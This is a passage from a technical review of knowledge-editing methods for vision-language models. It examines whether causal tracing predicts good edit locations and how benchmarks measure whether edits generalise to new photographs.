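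An example with two-entry vectors shows the consequences. Let the edit photograph have the key $(1, 0)$ and set $\lambda$ to 0. Let the first entry of a value be the support for "oboe" and the second the support for "nadaswaram", with the larger one deciding the answer. Before the edit, the matrix gives "oboe" for everything:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The editor wants the value $(0, 1)$ for the edit photograph, so $d = (-1, 1)$.

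| Photograph | Key | Share of the change | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited nadaswaram | (1, 0) | 100% | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A second nadaswaram | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A real oboe | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | (1.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |

After the edit, the model also calls the second nadaswaram a nadaswaram, and it still calls the oboe an oboe, though by a small margin. If gradient descent had produced the stronger value $(0, 2)$, the output for the oboe would have been $(0.8, 1.2)$, and the model would have called it a nadaswaram.

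A third nadaswaram, photographed from an odd angle, has the key $(0.5, 0.87)$. It receives only 50% of the change, less than the oboe does, so any value strong enough to correct this photograph would also rename the oboe. The similarity between keys therefore determines both image generality and side effects. A good edit requires the keys of all nadaswarams to be close together and the keys of everything else to be far from them.

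Unrelated keys should ideally be at right angles to one another, because their dot product is then zero. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) notes that a linear store can return each value separately if all its keys are at right angles. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which concerns edits to long passages of text, relies on the same property to keep edits from interfering with each other. But a space with 11,008 dimensions has room for at most 11,008 such keys, and a layer of a language model probably has to handle far more distinct inputs than that, so some overlap is unavoidable.

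### How ROME accounts for common keys

MultEdit's penalty treats a change to the weights as equally costly in every direction. ROME, the text-model editor from Meng and colleagues, instead penalises changes to what the matrix returns for ordinary text. Before any edit, they run text from Wikipedia through the model, collect the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$, and compute $C = KK^\top$. This records which entries of the keys tend to be active together. The edited matrix is then

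$$W = W_0 + \frac{(z - W_0k)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix, this is MultEdit's formula with $\lambda = 0$. Otherwise, another input with key $k'$ receives a share $k^\top C^{-1}k'/k^\top C^{-1}k$ of the change, so the edit responds less to patterns common to many keys.

In the two-entry example, suppose the entries are often active together, so that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

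The second nadaswaram's share then falls from 80% to 50%, and the oboe's falls from 60% to 20%. With the original value $(0, 1)$, the edit no longer carries over to the second nadaswaram. With the stronger value $(0, 2)$, which misnamed the oboe before, the model names both instruments correctly. The covariance has widened the range of values that are neither too weak nor too strong. This result depends on the numbers chosen here, and a different $C$ could bring the two instruments closer together. Keys from questions about pictures may also have different statistics from keys from Wikipedia text, so anyone adapting ROME to photographs should probably estimate $C$ from photographs and questions.

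Meng and colleagues take two more precautions that MultEdit does not. They average the key over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name, and they fit the value with the same texts, so that the edit depends less on one context. They also add a loss term that keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the originals. This is meant to stop the edit from changing what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

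For images, the first precaution would mean averaging the key over several photographs. In the example with $\lambda = 0$ and no covariance, the average of the two nadaswaram keys is $(0.9, 0.3)$, and both photographs then receive the full change. But the oboe also receives more of the change, 87% instead of 60%. Averaging helps only if it keeps the features nadaswarams share with each other and removes those they also share with other instruments.

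Most later editors in this family change several layers. As *SUIT* (2025) explains, they find a single change to the hidden state after the last edited layer, then divide it among the layers. Each layer still needs a key, so overlapping keys remain a problem.

### How similar real keys are

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this overlap in LLaMA-2, a text-only model, using the similarity $k^\top C^{-1}k'$ from ROME's formula. They showed that an edit succeeds only if this similarity is above some minimum for every way of referring to the subject and below some maximum for everything else.

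Real keys met neither requirement. Rewording the subject's name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally reduced the key's similarity to the original from 1.0 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys were close to those of the edited subjects. For Michael Jordan, the closest was a passage about basketball ending in "Kobe".

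The failures also appeared in the edited models' answers. Models edited with ROME gave the new answer to every original question but to only 63% of questions with a reworded subject. Yan and colleagues then trained a small module to move the keys of reworded subjects towards the edit's key. This raised the figure to 76% for rewordings not used in the module's training, but reduced locality by 1.5 points. The improvement suggests that dissimilar keys caused part of the failure.

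These experiments used no pictures. Photographs of one kind of instrument probably vary at least as much as the ways of writing one name, so there is little reason to expect their keys to be more consistent.

### What the linear picture leaves out

The formula is exact for one matrix and one input vector, but the edited layer's output then passes through many nonlinear layers before the model picks the most likely token. For a photograph that receives 80% of the change, the model may therefore give the new answer in full or not at all. Yan and colleagues simplify this by assuming that a single attention layer connects the edit to the output, so their exact limits on similarity are less certain than the measurements.

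The model also uses the edited matrix at every token position, including the visual tokens and the other words in the question. One edit can therefore shift many vectors in the same input, and later layers can combine those shifts. The formula gives each shift separately but not their joint effect on the answer.

Another complication is that the key depends on the words as well as the picture. MultEdit edits layer 2, where only a few attention layers have been able to pass information from the photograph to the token "instrument". Basu and colleagues found that this kind of token drew most strongly on the picture in the first attention layer, and mainly on about the last 36 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, which correspond to the bottom row and a half of patches. They suspect that these visual tokens summarise the image, but they did not test this.

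If the words contribute most of the key, the edit will be hard to confine to one instrument. Suppose the words account for 90% of the key's squared length and the picture for 10%, and the two parts are at right angles. The same question about a photograph of a trumpet would then receive about 90% of the change, even if the two pictures had nothing in common. The model might call any pictured instrument a nadaswaram if the question contained the words "this instrument". This is a real possibility in LLaVA, where the identity of a pictured thing becomes clear only in later layers.

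### What MultEdit achieved

Basu and colleagues (2024) tested MultEdit on about 450 picture questions that LLaVA-7B had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people, brands and companies. MultEdit corrected every answer. The mean probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 when the question was reworded. Accuracy on unrelated picture questions fell by 1.5 points.

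They also inserted facts about rare landmarks, with questions such as "In which country is this island located?" The mean probability of the right answer reached 0.83, and 0.79 when the questions were reworded, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4 points. In both experiments, MultEdit outperformed two forms of fine-tuning on every measure.

These results show that changing one early matrix can correct an answer, and that the correction can still hold when the question is reworded. The generalization test kept the image that the key came from, so it did not test whether the edit works for another picture of the same thing. It therefore left out the variation between photographs that would make a concept edit difficult.

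The test for side effects was also fairly weak. The unrelated questions came from other collections, so few of them are likely to have repeated an edited question with a different picture. The test would therefore have missed most cases where an edit changed the model's answer to a question's wording, regardless of the picture. Basu and colleagues also measured accuracy instead of checking whether each answer stayed the same, so any unrelated answers that an edit corrected would partly offset those it spoiled.

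### Changing the visual tokens, the neurons or the weights

VisEdit, from Chen and colleagues, leaves the model's weights alone and changes the hidden states of the visual tokens. It uses an adapter, a small trained module placed between two layers. To make an edit, VisEdit runs the photograph, question and new answer through the model and stores the hidden states at the adapter's layer. When a new photograph arrives, the adapter compares its visual tokens with the stored states and computes a change for each one. A second module, the influence mapper, gives each visual token a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The new hidden state is

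$$h_i^{new} = h_i + s_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the adapter's proposed change. For the nadaswaram, the strength should be high on the instrument and low on the player's clothes.

Chen and colleagues train both modules beforehand on many example edits, rewarding correct answers on reworded questions and alternative images and penalising changes to unrelated answers. Without the influence mapper, image locality in LLaVA fell from 94% to 84%. VisEdit changes only visual tokens, so it cannot affect answers to questions without a picture. This gives it 100% text locality by design, but it also means that edits cannot add knowledge for the model to use in those answers.

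*DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second adapter for the words. It changes the word tokens at layer 16 and the visual tokens at layer 19. A gate turns on both adapters only if the hidden state at the last token of a new input is similar enough to the one stored from the edit. Otherwise, the original model answers alone.

DECODE, from Fu and colleagues, edits individual neurons. MultEdit changes the output vectors of all the neurons in a layer, in proportion to their activation on the edit photograph, and pushes them all along the same line. DECODE changes only the neurons with high contribution scores and learns a separate offset $o_u$ for each. If $x_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ on a new input, the layer's output shifts by

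$$\sum_{u} x_u\,o_u$$

summed over the chosen neurons in that layer. The edit therefore affects any input that activates those neurons, whether or not it has anything to do with the nadaswaram.

Fu and colleagues score the neurons twice, once with a text question that names the subject and once with a picture question that does not. They then learn the offsets in two stages, one for the text neurons and one for the image neurons. Editing the text neurons first worked better in LLaVA, while the reverse order worked better in InstructBLIP.

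LDKE, from Gu and colleagues, changes the weights of the MLP layers it selects for each edit. It starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to update the weights. For one token, that gradient is $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the vector entering the weight matrix and $\delta$ measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output. This has the same form as MultEdit's update, so a plain gradient step would also affect other inputs in proportion to their similarity with $x$. LDKE passes $x$ and $\delta$ through a network trained on earlier edits, much as MEND does, and this network produces the weight change. A gate then selects the edited or original weights for each new input.

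The editors depend on localization to different degrees:

| Editor | What it changes | How the place is chosen | What limits the reach of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultEdit | One MLP matrix | Tracing points to early layers, and trials pick layer 2 | Similarity between keys |
| VisEdit | Hidden states of visual tokens | Contribution scores for layers and image regions | A strength for each visual token |
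| DualEdit | Hidden states of visual and word tokens | Trials of different layers | An on-off gate |
| DECODE | Output vectors of chosen neurons | Contribution scores for neurons | Activation of the chosen neurons |
| LDKE | Weights in chosen MLP layers | A score for each layer, computed for each edit | An on-off gate |

DECODE and LDKE depend on localization for every edit because they can change different neurons or layers for different facts. VisEdit uses it once to choose a layer and again to train the influence mapper. DualEdit depends on it least, because Shi and colleagues chose layers 16 and 19 based on where adapters worked best, though they also studied how sensitive the model was to noise at each layer.

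Good results from these editors are only indirect evidence that the localization was right. VisEdit, DualEdit and LDKE all contain modules trained on many example edits, and such training can partly make up for a poor choice of layer.

### What a gate implies about the knowledge

In MultEdit, a photograph other than the edited one can receive any share of the change. A gate instead applies the whole change or none of it, depending on whether the input is similar enough to the edit. LDKE sets the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In the two-entry example, the second nadaswaram has a similarity of 0.8 with the edit and the oboe has 0.6. A gate using those keys and LDKE's threshold would apply the full change to both, while a threshold of 0.7 would exclude the oboe.

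Gu and colleagues therefore train a classifier to separate related inputs from unrelated ones before the comparison. In BLIP2-OPT, related questions about the edit photograph had an average similarity of 0.75 with the edit, and unrelated questions about the same photograph had 0.68. The classifier changed these averages to 0.70 and 0.30.

Shi and colleagues tested DualEdit with and without its gate, again in BLIP2-OPT. Adding the gate raised image locality from 72% to 99.9% and left edit success (98.3%) and both kinds of generality unchanged. The gate evidently opened for almost all the inputs that needed the edit and stayed closed for almost all the others. This is a good result for anyone who only wants correct answers, but the much less impressive 72% is the better measure of how far the edit itself interferes with the rest of the model.

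When a gated editor's gate stays closed, the original model answers, and if that model called a nadaswaram an oboe before the edit, it still does. A high locality score therefore does not show that the edit changed only the knowledge about nadaswarams, because the gate could hide the effects of a badly placed edit. The editor is more accurately described as adding a correction that applies under certain conditions than as replacing what the model knew.

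*ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and does not change the model at all. It stores corrections as sentences, along with a user's reasons for them and the parts of the image that support those reasons. For the nadaswaram, a user might supply the sentence "The instrument has a flaring bell" and a crop of the bell. When a new photograph and question resemble a stored entry, ReasonEdit adds the relevant sentences to the prompt. Otherwise, it adds nothing. LDKE's corrections are edited weights and ReasonEdit's are sentences, but both methods leave the original model intact and use a similarity test to decide when to apply a correction.

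Without a gate, the change to the weights is present for every input, so locality tests measure its side effects directly. The old knowledge may still survive, though. Yan and colleagues point out that an edit like ROME's adds a new value to the old ones instead of removing them. MultEdit does the same, since its formula for $W$ still includes $W_0$. For the photograph used for the edit, the added term cancels the old value almost completely. But if another photograph of a nadaswaram receives only half of the change, half of the old error remains, and the later layers may still turn that into "oboe".

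## Whether the located place is the best place to edit

Locate-then-edit methods assume that the layer where a model holds a fact is also the best layer to change. To correct a model that calls a nadaswaram an oboe, for example, they would find the layer most responsible for that answer and edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using a text-only model and editing one fact at a time. They found that localization results were almost useless for predicting where an edit would work.

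### Tracing and editing 652 facts

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. Each fact came with a false answer for the edit to insert. For example, one edit was meant to change the model's answer for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

Causal tracing measured each layer's role in each fact. It restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers together and recorded the highest recovery rate at any token. For many facts, the recovery rate peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

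They then edited each fact separately at nine different layers with ROME and scored each edit by

$$S = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(a) - P_{\text{before}}(a)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(a)}$$

where $a$ is the new answer. If the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is about 0.90.

Edits at layer 6 scored slightly lower for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). If the assumption were right, they would have scored higher. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

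Hase and colleagues also compared two regressions. The first predicts the score $S_{j,l}$ of fact $j$ at layer $l$ from the layer alone, and the second adds the tracing effect $T_{j,l}$:

$$S_{j,l} = \beta_l + \varepsilon_{j,l}$$

$$S_{j,l} = \beta_l + \gamma_l\,T_{j,l} + \varepsilon_{j,l}$$

The regression fits a separate $\beta_l$ and $\gamma_l$ for each layer, and $\varepsilon_{j,l}$ is the part of the score it doesn't explain. The share of the variation in scores that a regression explains, $R^2$, was 0.947 with the layer alone, 0.016 with the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 with both.

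The figure of 0.947 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation is between one layer where ROME cannot work and eight where it nearly always does. Among those eight, there is very little variation for the tracing effect to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. The prediction errors they report imply an average near zero at the last layer. ROME changes the output at the last token of the subject's name, and after the last layer no attention module remains to carry that change to the position where the model gives its answer.

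Reworded prompts give a fairer test because success on them varies much more from fact to fact. For these prompts, the layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.279, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.303. For prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone, adding the tracing effect raised $R^2$ from 0.011 to 0.015. The tracing effect therefore adds little even when the layer leaves most of the variation unexplained.

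Noisy traces could also hide a real connection between location and edit success, but the noise would have to be extreme to explain Hase and colleagues' result. They traced each fact with a single prompt, and Benz and colleagues found that rewording a sentence could move the traced layer by up to eight layers. But even if two traces of the same fact correlated at only 0.5, a perfect underlying relationship would still produce a measured correlation of about 0.7.

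Another possibility is that most facts are spread over so many layers that an edit to any layer affects part of them. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised $R^2$ from 0.927 to 0.929. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

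### Making the edit more like the trace

Inserting a false fact is a different task from causal tracing, which recovers a true fact from a corrupted input. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table describes each kind of edit for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives the largest increase in $R^2$ that the tracing effect gave with any editor.

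| Kind of edit | What it changes | Largest gain in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | Raises the probability of "Paris" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Raises the answer the model gives when noise hides the name | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Lowers the probability of "Seattle" | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Raises the probability of "Seattle" | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Raises the probability of "Seattle" while noise hides the name | 0.032 |

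The low figure for fact erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a model holds a fact ought to help with removing it. Hase and colleagues found a noticeable positive relationship only for fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even there the tracing effect explained only 3.2% more of the variation. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the trace.

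### How an edit can override other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them.

The way ROME finds its new value makes this plausible. Suppose the layers that hold the original fact add five units of support for "Seattle" to the final sum. ROME adjusts the value at its chosen layer until the model answers "Paris". If that takes eight units of support for "Paris", the search can supply them from layer 6 even if the support for "Seattle" comes from layers 16–20. Because the search can compensate for a poorly chosen layer, a successful edit is only weak evidence that the layer was the right one.

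The hypothesis does not explain why new information can enter at so many depths even though transformer layers are not interchangeable. Swapping layers badly damages a model because later layers depend on getting the right kind of input. Hase and colleagues left this question for future work. One direct test would be to edit layer 6 and then check whether layers 16–20 still make "Seattle" a more likely output.

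If edits work by overriding the old answer, the choice of layer could matter more for new photographs than for the one used in the edit. The edit may only partly take effect on another photograph of a nadaswaram, and the model could then give the old answer again. Editing the layer that produces the mistake might avoid this. The small gain on reworded prompts in GPT-J offers little support for this idea, but a new photograph changes the input much more than rewording a sentence does.

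The best layer also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject before the edit, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to the same text. Edits in later layers generally lowered it less, although edits in earlier layers tended to do better on the other measures. An equivalent test for a concept edit would check whether the model still treats the nadaswaram as a wind instrument after learning its name.

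Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. But they argue that tracing shows where a model carries information, not where a change will have the best effect, which is what an editor needs to know. They tested two text-only models with at most six billion parameters, using short English prompts and a handful of methods, and they warn that other models and kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

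### Successful edits at random places

Researchers also often use edits to infer where a concept is held. For example, if changing certain neurons makes a model answer "nadaswaram", they may take this as evidence that those neurons hold the concept. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where this reasoning fails.

One study examined truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a text-only model with 1,024 attention heads, the small units that make up its attention modules. It began with an existing method, inference-time intervention, which trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. To make the model more truthful, it adds to each selected head's output a vector that points from the average output for false answers towards the average for true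 ones.

Wang and Veitch first repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, which did clearly worse than the selected heads on a score combining truthfulness and informativeness. But the comparison was biased, because the same activations determined both which heads the method selected and which vectors it added. A head with a poor classifier probably also got a poor vector.

They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The edit changes a layer's output $r$ to

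$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h\,b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $H$ is the set of heads chosen for the edit, and $W_h$ is the matrix that carries the output of head $h$ into the residual stream. Training finds the vectors $b_h$, which set the direction of the change, and the vector $a$, which sets its strength for each input.

With these stronger edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both worked about as well as an edit that could use every head. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the full edit, and none of those five had an accurate classifier.

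A single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength $a \cdot o$ can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. Truthfulness is a general tendency, so there may be more places from which to shift it than for one particular fact. The selected heads may still have some special role, because they kept a small advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of prewritten answers instead of what the model generated.

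Researchers need to compare a successful edit with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere in the model before treating it as evidence of where information is stored. If MultEdit makes LLaVA answer "nadaswaram" by changing layer 2, this shows that layer 2 can control the answer, but not that LLaVA stores the instrument's name there or that changing layer 20 could not have produced the same answer.

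### Comparing layers in vision-language models

Basu and colleagues made part of this comparison for MultEdit. Their version of tracing had identified early MLP layers, and editing those layers gave the right answer a higher probability on average than editing middle or late ones. Edits to middle and late layers still worked to some extent, which they note is similar to what Hase and colleagues found. Among layers 0–5, layer 2 gave the best results.

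Early edits could work better even if LLaVA held the fact somewhere else. MultEdit changes the output at the words that refer to the picture, and the change then has to reach the last token, mainly through attention in layers 16–17. An edit in layer 25 comes too late for most of that transfer, just as a ROME edit in GPT-J's last layer comes too late to affect the answer. Editing late layers at the last token would help to show whether early edits work better because of this timing or because early layers hold the fact.

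Gu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit with their editor, LDKE. The first always edited the last three layers. The second edited the layers with the highest causal tracing effects, which were apparently the same for every edit. The third used LDKE's own score to choose different layers for each edit.

The tests used related and unrelated questions about the edited picture. For the nadaswaram, a related question might be where people play the instrument, and an unrelated one might be what colour the player's shirt is. All scores are percentages.

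| Layers edited | Edit success | Text generality | Text locality | Related questions | Same-image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.77 | 93.09 | 96.43 | 70.90 | 19.83 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.22 | 93.33 | 96.78 | 75.01 | 17.43 |
| Chosen for each edit | 96.00 | 91.09 | 95.90 | 76.25 | 19.66 |

This comparison almost certainly used InternVL3.5, another open vision-language model, although its caption names Gemma 3. All five scores for the last three layers are identical to those Gu and colleagues report elsewhere for MEND on InternVL3.5, where MEND edited the last three layers. Gemma 3 edited with MEND answered only 47.00% of the related questions correctly.

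Editing the traced layers raises the score on related questions by about four points, and choosing layers separately for each edit adds another 1.24 points. Gu and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests and do not mention repeating the runs. A score of 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. They also report MEND's score on related questions as 71.90% in their text and 70.90% in their table, a difference nearly as large as the gain from choosing layers for each edit. That gain is too small to rely on, and the four-point gain, though more believable, also needs repeating.

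It is also unclear what caused the gain. LDKE selects layers only from the second half of the network, so they will usually be earlier than the last three. The improvement might come from moving away from the end of the model, where an edit can affect few later layers. To test this, Gu and colleagues would need to compare their method with editing a fixed set of layers around two thirds of the way through, and with editing random layers from the second half. If either did as well, localization would not be responsible for the improvement.

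The choice of layers made almost no difference to same-image locality, which was below 20% in all three cases. More than four fifths of the unrelated questions about the edited picture got a different answer after the edit. These scores probably come from LDKE without its gate. The full editor scored 23.54% on the same measure in InternVL3.5 and 73.25% on related questions.

### Evidence from diffusion and audio models

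Tracing can predict where edits will succeed well in one model and poorly in a similar one. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied text-only models that fill in a row of blank tokens over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. They moved an edit through the network four layers at a time and compared the success rate at each depth with the tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

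A faulty trace is unlikely to explain the low figure. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and the other on removing MLP outputs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. The figure was low because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had already fallen, as would be expected if those edits were overriding the other layers.

Both correlations should be read with some caution. Neighbouring edits shared three of their four layers, so the measurements were far from independent. Also, when edits succeed at most depths, small differences between them can change the ranking a lot.

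Tracing did not always find the best token either. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject's name. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token of the name. Park and Jo chose the layers to edit in each model by trying them.

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about tracing. They studied Qwen2-Audio, which answers spoken questions and, like most vision-language models, has an encoder that passes its output to a language model. Based on the three highest-ranked layers for each part of the model and each word position, they conclude that layers with stronger tracing effects are better places to edit. The scores below are averages of edit success, generality and locality.

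| Part of the model and word used | Highest-ranked layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, first word of the subject | 71.70 | 73.34 | 73.34 |
| Audio encoder, last word of the subject | 71.05 | 70.76 | 68.49 |
| Language model, first word of the subject | 51.77 | 32.33 | 51.54 |
| Language model, last word of the subject | 56.47 | 57.63 | 63.88 |

The highest-ranked layer gave the best edit in only two of the four cases. In the last row, the third-ranked layer beat the highest-ranked one by more than seven points. Tracing may still have found a good general region, but the comparison cannot test this because it includes no low-ranked layers. Chung and colleagues have better support for a narrower claim about the audio encoder, where the first word had the stronger tracing effect and also gave better edits at all three layers.

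### Why averages cannot answer the question

Basu and colleagues compared layers by averaging results over many edits, as did Park and Jo. These averages can show whether tracing finds a good layer for a typical fact. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to choose which layer to edit for that fact, and the two questions can have opposite answers.

Suppose a researcher traces and edits two items at two layers, with these invented results:

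| Item | Tracing effect, layer 2 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit score, layer 2 | Edit score, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaswaram | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On average, tracing identifies the better layer to edit, since layer 2 has both the stronger tracing effect and the better edits. Within each layer, though, the item with the stronger tracing effect has the lower edit score. A researcher who followed each item's own trace would edit the nadaswaram at layer 2 and the bridge at layer 20, for an average score of 0.5. Editing both at layer 2 would give 0.8.

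ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a layer chosen from averaged tracing results. Edits there nearly always worked, but they worked no better for facts with stronger tracing effects.

The success of early layers in LLaVA and the correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA are therefore both compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so their tracing and editing results can't be compared fact by fact. LDKE comes closer to allowing this comparison because it chooses layers for each edit, but Gu and colleagues report only the average result, not whether edits with higher layer scores worked better.

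### A fact-by-fact test with photographs

A literature search found no fact-by-fact test of this kind in a vision-language model, though one may exist. Such a test would be fairly simple to design, and LLaVA-1.5-7B is a natural choice of model because several groups have already traced it.

The researcher would need several hundred concepts that the model can name, since causal tracing measures how well the model recovers an answer it already gives. This excludes concepts the model cannot recognise, which may include the nadaswaram. If the model calls it an "oboe", the researcher could trace that wrong answer to look for the layers that produce the mistake. The researcher should analyse these cases separately, because those layers may not be the best place to add the correct name.

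Researchers should trace each concept in several photographs, which would reduce the noise and show whether the concept has a stable location. In each photograph, they would replace only the object, as in *V-SEAM*, and then restore the clean output of each MLP layer in turn.

The next step is to edit every concept separately at every layer, restoring the original weights after each edit. With 500 concepts and 32 layers, this takes 16,000 edits. The researcher should tune the editor for each layer, because settings developed for layer 2 would give that layer an unfair advantage. The editor should also have no gate, because a gate could hide the side effects of a bad choice of layer.

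The main score should be the share of new photographs that the edited model names correctly. Edit success would be less useful because it would probably be close to 100% at most layers, as it was for ROME in GPT-J. The researcher should also record how many unrelated answers about the same pictures change.

The two regressions from the GPT-J study would then show how much the tracing effect adds to the choice of layer. A more practical comparison would use half of the concepts to find the best single layer. The researcher would then edit each remaining concept separately at that fixed layer, at the top layer in its own trace, and at the top layer in the trace of another randomly chosen concept, and compare the results.

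If a concept's own trace did better than the borrowed trace, localization would contain information about that concept. To be worth using in an editor, it would also have to do better than the fixed layer. It could easily pass the first test and fail the second, which is roughly what happened with fact forcing in GPT-J.

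## Testing the edit on other photographs

Image generality measures whether a model edited to name the nadaswaram in one photograph also gives the new answer for other pictures. The score depends heavily on which pictures the testers choose. Fine-tuning the visual part of LLaVA-1.5 scored 97.55% when the test used a second photograph of the same landmark or person. A similar method scored 25.1% in Qwen3-VL 4B when the test used a different object of the same kind.

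### Generated pictures and second photographs

*Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing vision-language models. Its edits correct poor answers and captions from BLIP2-OPT, such as one that called a barrier a ladder. Cheng and colleagues made a new picture for each edit by giving a caption of the original photograph to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

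The new picture can only be as accurate as the caption. Given the caption "a musician plays at a wedding", the generator may draw a violinist. Even if the word "nadaswaram" is in the caption, the generator may be unable to draw one. A low score could therefore result from a wrong picture rather than a failed edit.

Their formula for image generality is also flawed, because it checks only whether $f'(\tilde v,q)=f'(v,q)$, meaning that the edited model gives the same answer for the new picture $\tilde v$ as for the original $v$. An edit that failed and left the answer as "oboe" for both pictures would pass. Shi and colleagues, who test their editor DualEdit on the same pictures, avoid this by comparing the answer with the one the edit was meant to produce.

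Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *VLKEB*, replaced the generated pictures with real ones from a knowledge graph that links each entity to several photographs. They used CLIP to find pairs of similar photographs of the same entity, then checked by hand that the photographs in each pair differed in perspective or appearance. One of their edits makes a model call Wichita Falls "Fort Smith", and they test it by showing the model another photograph of Wichita Falls.

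Choosing image pairs with high CLIP similarity makes the test easier. It probably helps LLaVA-1.5 in particular, because its image encoder is a CLIP model and will tend to turn such a pair into similar visual tokens. Huang and colleagues tested six editors on five models, and 25 of the 30 image-generality scores were above 95%. The two lowest, 62.28% in Qwen-VL and 82.39% in mPLUG-Owl2, came from fine-tuning the visual part of the model.

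Huang and colleagues credit the high scores to image encoders that handle similar pictures well. But an editor can also score highly by applying the new answer too widely. SERAC, which uses a separate model to answer questions it classifies as relevant to the edit, reached 99.93% image generality in LLaVA-1.5, but it also changed about 98% of the answers to similar questions about similar pictures of other things. It was probably responding more to the wording of the question than to the picture.

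Scores were equally high on a medical benchmark whose test sounds harder. *MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each edit image with a randomly chosen image of the same medical entity from its collection, and 17 of its 18 scores were above 97%. Medical images of one kind may look alike, which would make the test easier. Most of the editors also changed the answers to more than 70% of unrelated medical picture questions, so some of them had probably again attached the new answer to the question rather than the image. This can't fully explain the high scores, because MEND scored above 99% and left more than 91% of those unrelated answers unchanged.

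### How CulturalBind tests a concept

CulturalBind, from Nikandrou and colleagues, tests whether an edit carries over to a different instance of the same category. It contains 3,216 images of 1,090 concepts from 14 regions. Foods and drinks make up almost 40% of the concepts, and 152 belong to music and the performing arts.

Nikandrou and colleagues took the concepts from two existing collections and removed named people, places and organisations, which have no other instances to test. Where a concept had only one image, they searched for more under open licences. They then used GPT-5.2 to discard images that did not show the concept clearly and images that contained its name in writing, since a model could read the answer. They inspected the images from two of the three sources by hand and removed another 96. Native speakers had already checked the images from the third.

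This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy but also makes the test easier. GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject atypical examples and objects largely hidden by something else, so it would probably have rejected a nadaswaram of an unusual make or one mostly behind a player's hands.

Nikandrou and colleagues split the data by concept, so an editor that needs training, such as MEND, trains on different concepts from those it is tested on. The 871 recognition failures they corrected in Qwen3-VL 4B come from a test split with 35% of the concepts, or about 380. Many of the edits must therefore teach the same concept as another edit, starting from a different photograph, so the 871 results are not fully independent.

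### Single edits on new instances

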